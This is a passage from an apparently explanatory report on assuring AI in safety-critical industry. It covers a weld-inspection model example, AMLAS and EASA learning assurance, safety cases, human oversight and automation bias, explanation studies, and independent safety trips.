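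The investigators still have the film, so they photograph it with an old camera A and run model 1.4 on both this image and the one from camera B. The score is 0.78 with camera A and again 0.31 with camera B. The film and the model are the same, so the difference must come from the image. The camera B image has less contrast in dark areas, and the faint line where the metal did not fuse has almost disappeared. If the model had missed the defect with both cameras, the investigators would next have checked whether dataset 3.1 contained enough defects of this kind.

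Investigators can then search the log for every film that the model cleared with camera B, and radiographers can reread those films. If the log did not identify the camera, the plant might have to reread every film since the model entered service. If the supplier had overwritten model 1.4 with an update, the investigators could not have repeated the comparison.

None of this shows which image features the neural network relied on. The plant can go back to camera A without knowing this, but the developer might need to know it to build a model that works with both cameras.

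### Two ways to organise the work

Engineers cannot trace a learned model's low-level design to requirements as they can with conventional aviation code. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the aviation standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, also describes this gap. EASA addresses it with *learning assurance*, which checks the data and the training process as well as the finished model.

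Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. The left side goes down from requirements to detailed design, and the right side goes back up through tests at each level. EASA extends this to a W for parts that use AI. The developer defines the requirements, prepares the data, trains the model and tests it. They then convert the model for the equipment that will run it, test it again and check the complete system against the original requirements. Parts without AI still follow the conventional V in parallel. EASA (2024) reported that the MLEAP research project had turned the W into a general development procedure.

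The W also includes a step for verifying the checks themselves. For example, the developer must confirm that the tests covered every pair of operating conditions, because a weld reader might do well on thick welds and on low-contrast images but fail on low-contrast images of thick welds.

AMLAS, from the University of York, organises similar work around a safety case. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, first set out the method, which has six stages:

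1. Define the model's role in the wider system, its environment and the hazards.
2. Translate the system's safety requirements into requirements for the model, and show that they are equivalent.
3. Show that the training and test data are suitable for those requirements.
4. Justify how the developers trained and chose the model.
5. Test the model on inputs that it did not see in training.
6. Show that it still meets the safety requirements once installed.

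Teams can return to an earlier stage. For example, if the weld reader fails on blurred images in stage 5, they may need a stricter requirement in stage 2 and more data in stage 3. Paterson and colleagues designed AMLAS for models that learn from labelled examples before deployment, not primarily for LLMs.

A company can use many of the same records for both methods. The W process gives it a list of objectives to meet, while AMLAS also provides templates for arguing that meeting them makes the system safe.

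### From records to a safety case

A safety case connects the records to a conclusion. Engineers often draw it in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard kind of diagram that breaks a claim into smaller claims until each has direct evidence. The diagram also states the context in which each claim holds. For the weld reader, a simplified version might read:

- Main claim: the plant can safely use model 1.4 to screen weld films.
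- Context: camera A, welds 10–40 mm thick, and radiographers checking 5% of cleared films.
- Supporting claim: the model finds at least 90% of each type of defect. Evidence: the test on 87 defects.
- Supporting claim: films in service resemble those in the test. Evidence: monitoring of brightness, contrast and blur.
- Supporting claim: a missed defect will not cause a leak by itself. Evidence: an analysis of the plant's other layers of protection.

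When the plant replaces the camera, the test report is still accurate but no longer supports the main claim, because the context has changed. A reviewer can see this from the diagram without knowing anything about neural networks.

AMLAS provides argument patterns with blanks for each system's details. These save work and spread good practice, but Paterson and colleagues caution that reusing an argument in the wrong setting can be dangerous. For example, a pattern from medicine might rely on a doctor looking at every image, which would not happen with the weld reader.

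### What is the status of the technical standards?

ISO/IEC TR 5469 is the only finished document among the main standards documents on AI in safety functions and aircraft. It was published in January 2024 and is still current, but as a technical report it describes risks and methods without setting requirements.

ISO/IEC TS 22440 is meant to add the requirements. According to the *Artificial intelligence* project page of DIN, the German standards institute, Part 1 will cover AI inside safety functions, conventional safety functions that guard an AI system, and AI that engineers use to design or verify safety functions. Companies will have to use it together with existing functional safety standards. DIN still lists it as a project. The comment period for the committee draft of Part 3, which contains examples, has closed.

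In aviation, SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a joint standard, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. The first SAE ballot drew about 1,800 comments. In August 2025 the committee was aiming to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists ED-324 as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. Supporting information and example uses should follow by June 2027, so early applicants may have to work without them.

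The first edition will cover only models that learn from labelled examples and stay fixed in service, and only up to assurance level C. It will leave out information security and human factors. A weld reader fits the technical limits, but the standard is for aircraft and air traffic systems. An engine factory could therefore use the standard's methods but could not claim that it covers the factory's inspection tool.

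### Where tracing becomes difficult

Films that show defects are scarce, so developers are tempted to make more images from the ones they have. EASA allows them to rotate or crop images and to add artificial ones, but wants the test set to consist mainly of real data. Without good records of where each image came from, rotated copies of a single film could end up in both the training and test sets. Copies can also make a test look larger than it is. If 87 test images show only ten different defects, they provide little more evidence than ten images. Detecting all ten defects gives only 65% confidence that the model detects at least 90% of defects.

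Deciding which changes require new tests is also hard. EASA distinguishes four kinds of change to an approved model, shown here with examples for the weld reader:

| Change | What the company can mostly reuse | What it must look at again |
|---|---|---|
| Installation, such as another plant | Data quality rules and model design | Domain limits, data, training and tests |
| Application, such as looking for corrosion | Very little | Almost everything |
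| Training software, such as a newer version | Data | Training and tests |
| Equipment that runs the model | Data and training | Conversion and tests on the new equipment |

A new camera does not fit neatly into any of these categories, but it is much closer to a change of installation because it changes the images that the model receives. A purchasing department might class it as new equipment, which would let the company reuse all the old data. A company should therefore classify changes by their effect on the model's inputs. Photographing the old test films again with the new camera would be an easy first check, and it would probably have exposed the problem with camera B.

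Suppliers often treat training data and methods as trade secrets. When a company buys a model, EASA lets it rely on the supplier's documents for much of the training evidence. If those documents are inadequate, the company has to meet the objectives itself, which may be impossible without the data. The company also needs its own test set, but it can't easily check whether the supplier trained the model on the same films. It can avoid this overlap by testing with films made after the supplier finalized the model. Fingerprints can identify a model without revealing its contents. A supplier could also show its training records to an independent assessor rather than to customers.

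Language-model agents pose a different problem because investigators may not be able to reproduce what an agent did. Suppose an agent that looks up welding procedures and drafts inspection reports gives the wrong limit for an acceptable pore in one report. If it makes this mistake once in 50 runs, there is only an 18% chance that ten reruns will show it. The supplier may also have replaced the model since then, and the procedures may have changed.

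The log has to preserve the original event in full, including the agent's instructions, the model version, the documents it retrieved, each action with its result, and the final text. Investigators can then establish what happened without rerunning anything. They still need reruns to estimate how often an error occurs, and 150 correct reruns would show only that the error rate is probably below one in 50. The log should also include any reasoning the agent wrote down, but investigators should not assume it accurately describes how the model reached its answer.

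### A missing record at Boeing

An accident unrelated to AI shows how much can depend on one record. On 5 January 2024, a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 as the aircraft climbed through about 14,800 feet after leaving Portland, Oregon. Eight people suffered minor injuries. A door plug is a panel that fills an opening where some airlines have an exit. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded in *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) that four bolts securing the plug were already missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft.

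Workers at Boeing's factory in Renton had opened the plug so that others could repair nearby rivets. Boeing's rules required a removal record, which would have specified the steps for refitting the bolts and called for an inspection, but nobody created one. Someone closed the plug without the bolts, and insulation soon hid the gap. The inspector who signed off the area checked only the paperwork for documented problems, such as the rivets. None of the staff interviewed said they knew who had opened the plug, so the NTSB could not determine whether that person had enough training.

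The camera change in the invented example went wrong in a similar way. Someone altered an approved setup without having it reapproved, and later checks could not detect the change because it was missing from the records they relied on.

Boeing had written rules for removals, but the instruction ran to more than 50 pages and gave more exceptions than directions about when a record was needed. Boeing substantially revised it 11 times between 2013 and 2023, and it was involved in 16 compliance issues from 2018 to 2023. The FAA accepted Boeing's corrective actions, but the problems continued. Workers also had little practice removing door plugs. The NTSB found records of door plug removals from 2022 to September 2023 for only six aircraft, at a factory that was building roughly 30 or more a month.

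After the accident, Boeing and its supplier designed extra devices to hold the plug in place even without the bolts. Workers will not be able to fit the cabin's side panels until these devices are engaged, and the bolts will hang visibly from cords when someone removes them. In May 2025, Boeing was still working towards certification. The equivalent for the weld reader would be software that prevents model 1.4 from running with any camera that the approval does not list, which would be more reliable than expecting a purchasing clerk to remember a rule about AI.

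### Can a safety case become mere paperwork?

In his review of the Nimrod accident, Haddon-Cave concluded that the aircraft's safety case had become a paperwork exercise. The contractor presented the work as complete although it had left many hazards unresolved. He also criticised safety cases more generally for being too long, using obscure language and relying on outside consultants who were remote from the aircraft.

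An AI file could easily have the same problem. Software can save every training run automatically, so a developer can produce thousands of pages without thinking about any hazard. A company could also have all 11 records in the weld reader's table and still have an unsafe system. If an engineer had added camera B to the approval without testing it, the file would be complete, but the model would still miss the same defect.

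Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them short, easy to understand and in proportion to the risk, with the people who operate the equipment closely involved in writing them. He proposed calling them "risk cases" to discourage authors from starting with the conclusion that the system is safe.

The timing of a safety case also matters. The Nimrod safety case came late in the aircraft's life, when changes were expensive. Under AMLAS, teams build the safety case while they develop the model, so a poor test result can still change the design. Someone outside the team still needs the time and authority to look for ways the weld could leak despite the evidence in the file.

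The criticism applies more strongly to the argument than to the logs. People have to read and challenge the argument, so every unnecessary page makes it less useful. Length matters much less for the logs, because software can search them and nobody needs to read them until something goes wrong. A company can keep millions of log entries and still have a safety case of 20 pages.

Auditors can also learn more by testing whether the records are usable than by checking that the documents exist. They could pick a cleared weld film at random and ask the plant's staff to identify the camera and model version, find the test that justified using them together, and run the model again on the same image. Staff who can't do this during a routine audit are unlikely to manage it after a leak.

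## Can a person catch the system's errors, and do explanations help?

Human oversight is supposed to keep a bad weld out of service, while good records can only help explain why it leaked. Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design for oversight but doesn't specify what share of errors an overseer must catch, so only experiments can show how many people do catch. The results vary widely with the task, the person's expertise and the information on the screen.

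### What does an overseer need?

An overseer needs knowledge, time, information, authority and attention. For example, an inspector who checks circuit boards with an AI camera must know what a bad solder joint looks like and which defects the camera tends to miss. The inspector needs more than a second or two per board, and a picture sharp enough to show the fault. The inspector also needs permission to reject a board or stop the line without asking a manager whose bonus depends on output, and must still be paying attention in the fourth hour of a shift.

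Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring as signal detection, or picking out a few signs of trouble among many harmless signals. Productivity targets can make this harder if they reward staff for accepting the AI's outputs quickly.

Operators need information to use their authority over a system effectively. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which did not involve AI, the control room had no direct indication of how much coolant remained or that a relief valve had stuck open. The human factors society HFES calls these omissions major design failures because they left operators without the awareness they needed to make accurate decisions. An AI system that displays only its conclusion could leave operators similarly uninformed.

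### Why is it hard to supervise a reliable machine?

*Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, is the classic account of why people struggle to oversee automation. Designers automate what they can because they consider people unreliable, and leave people the rest, including the job of taking over when the automation fails. But an operator who rarely controls the process by hand gradually loses the skill to do so, and even a highly motivated person cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which almost nothing happens. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

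Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's 2010 review of the later experiments found that people monitor automation poorly mainly when other tasks compete for their attention. Automation bias affected experts as well as beginners, and teams as well as individuals. Neither training nor instructions reliably prevented it.

More recent studies mostly agree. In an experiment described in Paderborn University's *AI study shows*, people sorted geometric shapes and judged whether images were real, with advice from an AI that made mistakes. Telling them to question every suggestion did not improve their performance and tended to make it worse. Under the AI Act, overseers are supposed to remain aware of automation bias, but this result suggests that telling them to be wary may not help.

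Professional experience helps people catch an AI's errors, but they still miss many. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites an experiment in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Their accuracy was normally about 80% but fell to between 20% and 45% when the suggestion was wrong. The most experienced readers lost less accuracy than the others. In another experiment the paper cites, recruiters who had a better AI read CVs less carefully and did worse than recruiters whose AI was deliberately imperfect. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) cites a study in which 40 clinicians diagnosed knee injuries from scans. The study attributed 45.5% of their errors with AI assistance to automation bias.

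These figures describe what happens when the AI is wrong, or how the errors break down. They do not give the overall rate of harm, which also depends on how often the AI is wrong. An AI that errs once in 10,000 cases could cause less harm than an unaided expert even if people accepted every mistake.

Rarity also makes errors harder to catch. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues asked volunteers to look for objects in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the objects when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. Real defects are often much rarer than one in 100.

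### One hundred defects in 100,000 parts

Suppose a factory makes 100,000 parts, of which 100 are defective. Its AI system misses 5% of the defective parts and wrongly flags 2% of the good ones. It therefore flags 95 defective parts and 1,998 good ones, and an inspector examines all 2,093. As with the weld reader, reviewing the flagged parts will not reveal the five defective ones that the AI missed.

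Only about one flag in 22 marks a real defect. An inspector who has dismissed 20 false flags in a row will easily dismiss a true one. If inspectors dismiss one true flag in ten, another nine or ten defective parts escape, and the total number of escapes rises from 5 to about 15.

The table compares this with other arrangements. It assumes that the inspector recognises every good part and that an inspector working without AI finds 80% of the defects.

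| Arrangement | Defective parts that escape | Good parts scrapped | Parts a person examines |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone; factory scraps every flagged part | 5 | 1,998 | 0 |
| Inspector reviews flagged parts | 14.5 | 0 | 2,093 |
| Inspector also checks 2% of unflagged parts | 14.4 | 0 | 4,051 |
| Inspector alone | 20 | 0 | 100,000 |

Compared with using the AI alone, adding the inspector saves 1,998 good parts from rejection but lets 9.5 more defective parts through, or about one for every 210 good parts saved. That is probably acceptable for a plastic clip but probably not for a brake component, where the factory would do better to send every flagged part to a slower, more accurate test.

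In the table, random sampling of unflagged parts looks like a waste of effort because it nearly doubles the inspector's work and finds an average of one missed defect in every ten batches. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the five missed defects, the inspector would have to examine about 45% of the unflagged parts.

Sampling the unflagged parts is mainly useful for monitoring the AI. If the system deteriorated until it missed half of all defects, each batch would have 50 among its unflagged parts. Over three batches, a 2% sample would then have about an 80% chance of turning up two or more defects, provided the inspector recognises them. With the system working normally, the chance would be under 4%, so finding two in three batches is a good reason to investigate. Reviewing the flagged parts could give only a much weaker warning. The number of defects among them would fall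 from 95 to 50 per batch, but the factory would not know whether the AI had got worse or the parts had got better.

### Are people and AI better together?

In the inspection example, the AI and the inspector together let fewer defects escape than the inspector alone, but more than the AI alone. Many experiments have found a similar pattern. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments that had measured people alone, AI alone and both together. It reported the results as Hedges' *g*, roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. Combinations beat people alone by 0.64, a medium to large gain, but did worse by 0.23 than the better of the person or the AI.

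The outcome depended strongly on whether the person or the AI was better alone. In one of the experiments, people detected fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy and the AI with 73%, but together they reached only 69%. When the same researchers used bird photographs, people scored 81% and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. This is probably because people who are good at a task also know when to ignore the AI. If so, human review of individual outputs will help less as AI improves, unless the person has information that the AI lacks.

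A second analysis, by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone in *AutoAnalysis* (October 2026), covers only generative AI and uses 1,955 results from 420 papers. Combinations of people and AI were again better than people alone, by 0.53, and worse than the better of people alone or AI alone, by 0.35. The second figure is based on only 171 of the results, because most experiments did not test the AI alone. AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction, and the researchers checked just 30 papers at each stage. The agreement with the 2024 analysis, which used almost entirely different studies, makes the general pattern more credible.

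Medical studies often report better results. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reports that 76 of 87 studies found an improvement when clinicians used AI. Those studies compared clinicians who used AI with clinicians who didn't, so they do not contradict the other findings. They also reported that frequent false alarms made more work for reviewers, which would be a serious problem for an inspector with 1,998 false alarms.

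Averages like these are a poor guide to any particular plant. The participants in the 2024 analysis included doctors, students and people doing paid online tasks, and results differed greatly between experiments. More importantly, a company may want an overseer mainly to prevent one rare disaster. An experiment that measures average accuracy over a few dozen ordinary cases provides little evidence of whether an overseer would prevent it.

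Both analyses suggest that companies should divide work between people and AI differently. In over 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer. The 2026 analysis found better results where people and AI handled separate parts of a task, although this is a correlation and the studies may have differed in other ways. In a factory, the AI might measure every part while a person examines the few features the AI measures badly.

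### How do explanations work, and when do they mislead?

An explanation is supposed to help a person decide when to overrule the AI. Three common kinds are heatmaps, feature attributions and uncertainty estimates.

A *heatmap* colours the regions of an image that matter most to the AI's result. Some software compares each region with pictures of faultless products and colours whatever looks different, while other software estimates how much the model's score would change if each region changed. The map shows the inspector where to look but not what is wrong there. A bright patch on a solder joint could be a response to a crack or to a reflection. When the model misses a defect, the map may well highlight nothing, which could falsely reassure the inspector. Some maps are also poor evidence of how the model works. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of trained networks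 with random numbers and found that certain methods still produced maps very similar to those from before.

*Feature attributions* do the same for models that use numbers, such as sensor readings. A popular method borrows the Shapley value from game theory, which divides a team's winnings among its members. For a model with *n* inputs, the share of input *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

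where the sum covers every group of inputs S that leaves out *i*, and v(S) is the model's prediction when it has only the inputs in S. In words, the software adds the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much the prediction changes when input *i* arrives.

Suppose a model estimates a 10% chance of bearing failure with no readings, 40% with vibration only, 20% with temperature only and 80% with both. Vibration raises the estimate by 30 points if it is added first and by 60 if it is added after temperature. Its share is the average, 45 points, and temperature gets 25 by the same method. The two shares add up to the whole increase from 10% to 80%.

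The arithmetic is exact, but the result can still mislead. Most models cannot run with an input missing, so the software fills the gap with values from other records. If hot bearings in this plant always vibrate, the software may run the model on hot bearings that don't, a combination that never occurs. The shares also describe the model rather than the pump, so a technician who cools the bearing because temperature "contributed" 25 points might lower the reading without repairing anything.

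*Uncertainty estimates* help the overseer judge how far to rely on an output. The simplest is the model's own confidence score, which engineers can calibrate so that outputs scored at 90% are right about 90% of the time. Engineers can also train several models on the same task and treat disagreement between them as a warning. A third method, conformal prediction, uses a separate set of labelled examples to choose a range of answers that will include the right one in, say, 95% of cases.

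These methods work well only while new cases resemble the old ones. After a change of camera, a model can be confidently wrong, and several models trained on the same images may all make the same mistake. Good calibration also does not guarantee that a model can find defects. In the inspection example, a model that gave every part a 0.1% chance of being defective would be perfectly calibrated for the batch but could not distinguish defective parts from good ones.

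### What happened when factory workers got heatmaps?

The most relevant experiment for manufacturing took place at a Siemens factory in Switzerland. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) tested 48 of the factory's staff, who had almost 14 years of work experience on average. Each looked at 200 pictures of circuit boards, 28 of them defective, and had about ten seconds per picture. All saw a quality score from an AI, and a randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap of suspected defects.

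| Result | Score only | Score and heatmap | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 92.9% |
| Balanced accuracy (average of the success rates on good and defective boards) | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Wrong AI results overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | – |

Workers who saw only the score found fewer defects than the AI would have found alone, which suggests that losing one true flag in ten is realistic. Workers who saw heatmaps did about as well as the AI at finding defects and slightly better overall, without taking longer over each picture. This is good evidence that a clear visual explanation can help skilled people with a task they know.

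The evidence on catching the AI's errors is weaker than the percentages suggest. Judging by its accuracy figures, the AI misjudged only five of the 200 boards, passing two defective ones and flagging three good ones. The 96.9% and 86.4% therefore come from different people looking at the same five pictures. Defects made up 14% of the set, far more than most production lines would have, and the session lasted at most 35 minutes, so it could not test vigilance over a whole shift. The study also had no group working without AI.

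The researchers excluded two workers who had approved every board and six who ran out of time, but report that including them did not change the conclusions. Even so, a factory manager should worry about inspectors who approve everything.

The heatmaps may have helped mostly by showing people where to look. When Senoner and colleagues repeated the test with non-experts recruited online, heatmaps raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 percentage points, not far below the 7.7 points for factory staff. The gap would probably have been bigger if heatmaps mainly helped experts compare the AI's reasoning with their own knowledge.

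The same team also tested 113 radiologists on chest X-rays. Heatmaps again improved balanced accuracy, from 79.1% to 83.8%, but radiologists who had them overruled only 50.8% of the AI's wrong results, compared with 57.7% without them. The overall gain came from accepting more of the correct results. The paper reports no significance test for the difference in overruling, and the AI had again made only five errors, so heatmaps may not have made radiologists less critical. Even so, the result suggests that average performance can rise without any improvement in catching errors.

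The radiologists' results are also one of the better arguments for human oversight. With or without heatmaps, they found 90.4% of the images with lung lesions, while the AI alone found 71.4%. An expert who examines every image can add a great deal to a mediocre AI.

### Why do other experiments find less benefit?

The 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit from explanations or displays of the AI's confidence. Their 2026 update links explanations to larger gains over people working alone, but does not report a similar link for gains over the person or the AI alone, whichever performs better.

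One reason may be that the participants could not learn which explanations to believe. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examines the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis. Only ten included feedback, in at least some conditions, on whether participants' answers were right. The typical experiment had 30 cases, no practice round and no feedback. When people received explanations without feedback, the person and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31. When people received both, the combination tended to do better, by 0.3, though the margin of error includes zero. None of the studies varied feedback on purpose, so something else about those experiments may explain the difference.

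Wrong explanations can do lasting damage. *Don't be Fooled* (2024) reports an experiment with 160 people in which some participants got correct AI advice with an incorrect explanation. They picked up faulty reasoning from the explanation, did worse while they had the AI, and still understood the procedure less well afterwards. A factory that tests only whether its AI gives the right answer would not notice this until an inspector had to work without the AI.

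Feedback is much easier to provide in some jobs than in others. A circuit-board inspector can learn from an electrical test the same afternoon which rejected boards were faulty, but a radiographer who wrongly clears a weld may not find out for ten years, if ever. For such work, a company would have to collect cases with known answers and use them for regular practice.

### Do explanations help in a control room?

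Control-room operators, unlike inspectors, must work out what is happening to a process as it changes, often with several alarms sounding. In *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios…*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) studied this in a simulated formaldehyde plant. Their 92 participants were mostly chemical engineering students, with a few university staff, and none were working plant operators. After an hour of training, they dealt with three equipment failures. *Managing the unexpected* (2025), which uses the same experiment, describes four groups of 23 with different levels of support. The group with the most support had an AI system that recommended what to do.

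Some participants did not notice the AI's suggestions at first, and others skipped crucial steps while following them. The screen also showed the plant's ordinary written procedures. People who tried to follow both sometimes thought the two conflicted, and then tended to abandon the AI. Many preferred the familiar procedures and turned to the AI only when they were short of time.

The same research team found that the AI still helped people act sooner in the simplest scenario. Those using it switched a valve to manual control after 107 seconds on average, compared with 276 seconds for a similar group without it. In the hardest scenario, there was no significant difference. However, the AI's users scored lower when asked, during the task, about the state of the plant. This suggests they knew less about what was going on, which could matter if the AI later gave bad advice. The experiment did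 not test that, because the failures were in the plant's equipment and not in the AI.

Several of the problems had nothing to do with AI. One participant accidentally shut down the whole plant because the emergency button was the same blue as the button that closed a window. In the hardest scenario, a supervisor told participants to concentrate on the reactor alarm, but none of them managed to ignore the other alarms. Better explanations would not have solved either problem.

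The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations* summarises an exercise in which regulators, plant operators and technology developers discussed a hypothetical AI system that detects anomalies in a plant's live data. They concluded that explainability is essential for supporting a safety justification but is not enough by itself for applications with high safety implications. Those applications also need defence in depth, meaning several independent layers of protection, so that one failure cannot cause an accident.

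This is the judgment of experts who worked through a mock case in two workshops, not a measurement, but it fits the experimental evidence. An explanation may help an operator notice that the AI is wrong, but an operator who is busy, tired or persuaded will sometimes miss the error. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) describes one remedy that participants discussed, which is to check the AI's output against fixed rules or a physical model of the plant. If the AI reports that a pump is healthy when the flow through it is too low for the power it draws, a simple program can raise an alarm without any information about how the AI works.

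### The pilots Boeing expected

The safety assessment of the Boeing 737 MAX relied on pilots to respond in a way that nobody had properly tested. The aircraft's MCAS software, which was conventional software and not AI, moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. It used only one sensor at a time. Faulty readings activated it repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

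Boeing had considered that MCAS might act when it should not, and assumed that pilots would recognise the movement as a known kind of stabiliser fault and follow the existing procedure. The NTSB examined this assumption in 2019. Boeing's simulator tests had moved the stabiliser without simulating the sensor failure that would cause the movement in real flight. In the accidents, that failure also shook the control column and set off airspeed and altitude warnings. The crews therefore had to diagnose one problem while several alarms pointed to others, and they did not respond as Boeing had assumed.

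The pilots also lacked information about MCAS, because Boeing had left it out of their manual, and they had little time to respond. The usual assumption was that pilots would respond in four seconds, but a US House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic.

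The pilots had the authority and, in principle, the means to switch the system off. An AI system with a stop button could fail in the same way if its designers test the button but not whether a surprised operator will realise they need to press it while six other alarms are sounding. A realistic test has to start with the original fault and include everything that follows from it.

### What happens to people's skills?

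Oversight can also weaken over time because the AI does the work that used to keep people in practice. Gaube and colleagues list lack of practice and missing feedback among the causes. They cite a 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish centres where doctors had begun to use AI in colonoscopies. In examinations *without* AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before AI was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards.

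Those doctors had used AI for only a few months. But the study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so differences between patients or heavier workloads may explain some of the decline. Nobody seems to have published an equally direct measurement for factory inspectors or plant operators, though participants in the nuclear exercise raised the loss of skills as a concern.

Skill loss matters most where people are the fallback, as radiographers would be if the weld reader failed. Aviation has faced this problem for decades, and in 2013 the FAA encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often. A factory could similarly have inspectors check some batches without AI. This would take time, but it would also show how well they still perform alone.

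New staff are a harder problem, because someone who has always worked with AI may never have learned the skills that an experienced inspector can regain with practice. For them, practice batches would have to become proper training, with feedback on every mistake.

### Should companies have to prove that oversight works?

The policy researcher Ben Green made the best-known case against oversight rules in 2022, after reviewing 41 policies on government algorithms. He argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require and, worse, that the policies create a false sense of security. In his view, having a human nominally in charge makes it easier for an agency to adopt a flawed system and to blame that person afterwards.

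Green proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The public could then review the decision before the system went into use.

Gaube and colleagues agree with much of this criticism but think better design can help. They offer a template in which a company writes down what the AI does, who watches it, what signs they look for, how they decide and what they can do about a problem. They tried it on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found that two people shared responsibility for oversight, so each might leave a problem to the other. The American Nuclear Society's *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation* draws on experience from shipping, offshore energy and spaceflight to recommend clear lines of authority and displays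 that show what the automation is about to do.

Completing a template can expose a bad plan, but it does not show that a good plan works. Gaube and colleagues accept that overseers need performance tests and that it is hard to turn legal requirements into test criteria. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, says a regulator can easily check that a company has appointed and trained an overseer, but cannot tell from the system's output whether the overseer can catch an error. Bauer adds that this ability declines when the system performs well.

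Green is therefore right to demand evidence, and manufacturers can provide it more easily than the government agencies he studied. A manufacturer can cut a part open to check for a crack, but agencies often have no agreed way to establish whether an official made the right decision about a person.

A factory could mix parts with known defects into normal production and record how many get past the inspector. Airport security services do something similar by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage. By the calculation used earlier for the weld reader, an inspector who catches 29 out of 29 hidden defects has shown a detection rate of at least 90%, with 95% confidence. The defective parts should include some that the AI flags, to measure how often the inspector dismisses a true flag, and some that it misses, to test the sampling of unflagged parts.

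The test could overstate how well inspectors normally perform, because adding defects makes them less rare and could keep inspectors more alert than usual. The added defects also have to resemble real ones, and the factory must be certain of getting every test part back. Even so, an imperfect measurement is much better than assuming that a competent person will notice defects.

Responses to emergencies are harder to test, because emergencies are rare and no plant can stage a real one. Simulators are the best substitute, if the crews are working operators and do not know which fault is coming. The test should include wrong advice from the AI as well as faults in the plant. If good crews need 30 seconds to respond and the hazard develops in 10 seconds, explanations and training are unlikely to make them fast enough, and the plant needs protection that works without human action.

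## What protects people when nobody can intervene in time?

Where people are too slow to intervene, engineers have to build protection that acts automatically. They start by comparing how long a fault takes to cause harm with how long a person needs to notice it, diagnose it, decide what to do and act.

### How fast do things go wrong?

| Equipment | Typical time available | Can a person respond? |
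|---|---|---|
| Protective relay on a power line | About 0.1 seconds to detect a short circuit and cut the current | No |
| Press with a light beam 30 cm from the tool | 0.15 seconds from when a hand breaks the beam | No |
| Chemical reactor that has lost its cooling | Minutes to hours | Sometimes |
| Maintenance plan | Weeks or months | Yes, if someone notices the mistake |

The press figure is based on a hand speed of two metres a second. Even someone waiting for a light to flash takes about 0.2 seconds to press a button, so no supervisor could stop the press in time.

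Chemical reactors are harder to classify. At T2 Laboratories in Florida in 2007, a reactor exploded about ten minutes after staff reported a cooling problem, and four people died. An operator can act within ten minutes but may not have time to work out which action will help.

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) deals with this uncertainty by setting a generous default. Under its *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), inspectors should expect automatic protection against any fault that needs a response within about 30 minutes. The automatic system must also be able to cope alone for that long, for example by holding enough cooling water. ONR counts the 30 minutes from when the plant alerts the operator. A group of western European regulators counts from when the fault begins, so a late alarm leaves the operator less time to respond.

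The 30-minute figure is a cautious design assumption for complex reactors, not a measurement of how quickly people act. ONR lets simpler facilities argue for a different figure. It also cites international guidance that suggests allowing 60 minutes for work away from the control room.

### A trip that does not depend on the AI

The most familiar solution is to let the AI control the process and add a conventional trip. In a chemical reactor, the trip would have its own pressure sensor, a simple circuit or program that compares the reading with a fixed limit, and its own valve to shut off the feed. The trip doesn't depend on identifying why the pressure is rising or whether the AI caused it.

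Because the trip contains no AI, engineers can design and test it under the existing functional safety standards, IEC 61508 and, for chemical works and refineries, the more specific IEC 61511. The ISO/IEC technical report includes a non-AI safety function around AI-controlled equipment among the main uses it covers. With this arrangement, engineers also don't have to wait for new rules on AI inside safety functions. Voting on the third edition of IEC 61508-1 closed only on 13 November 2026, according to the *IEC 61508-1 ED3* page of Genorma, an online catalogue of standards.

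### How much protection do the layers add?

Engineers in the process industries estimate the combined effect with *layers of protection analysis*. They multiply the expected number of dangerous upsets a year by the probability that each layer fails when needed.

Suppose an AI controller causes one dangerous upset a year. An independent trip fails once in 100 demands, and an operator with enough time to respond to an alarm fails once in ten. The expected number of accidents a year is

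1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001

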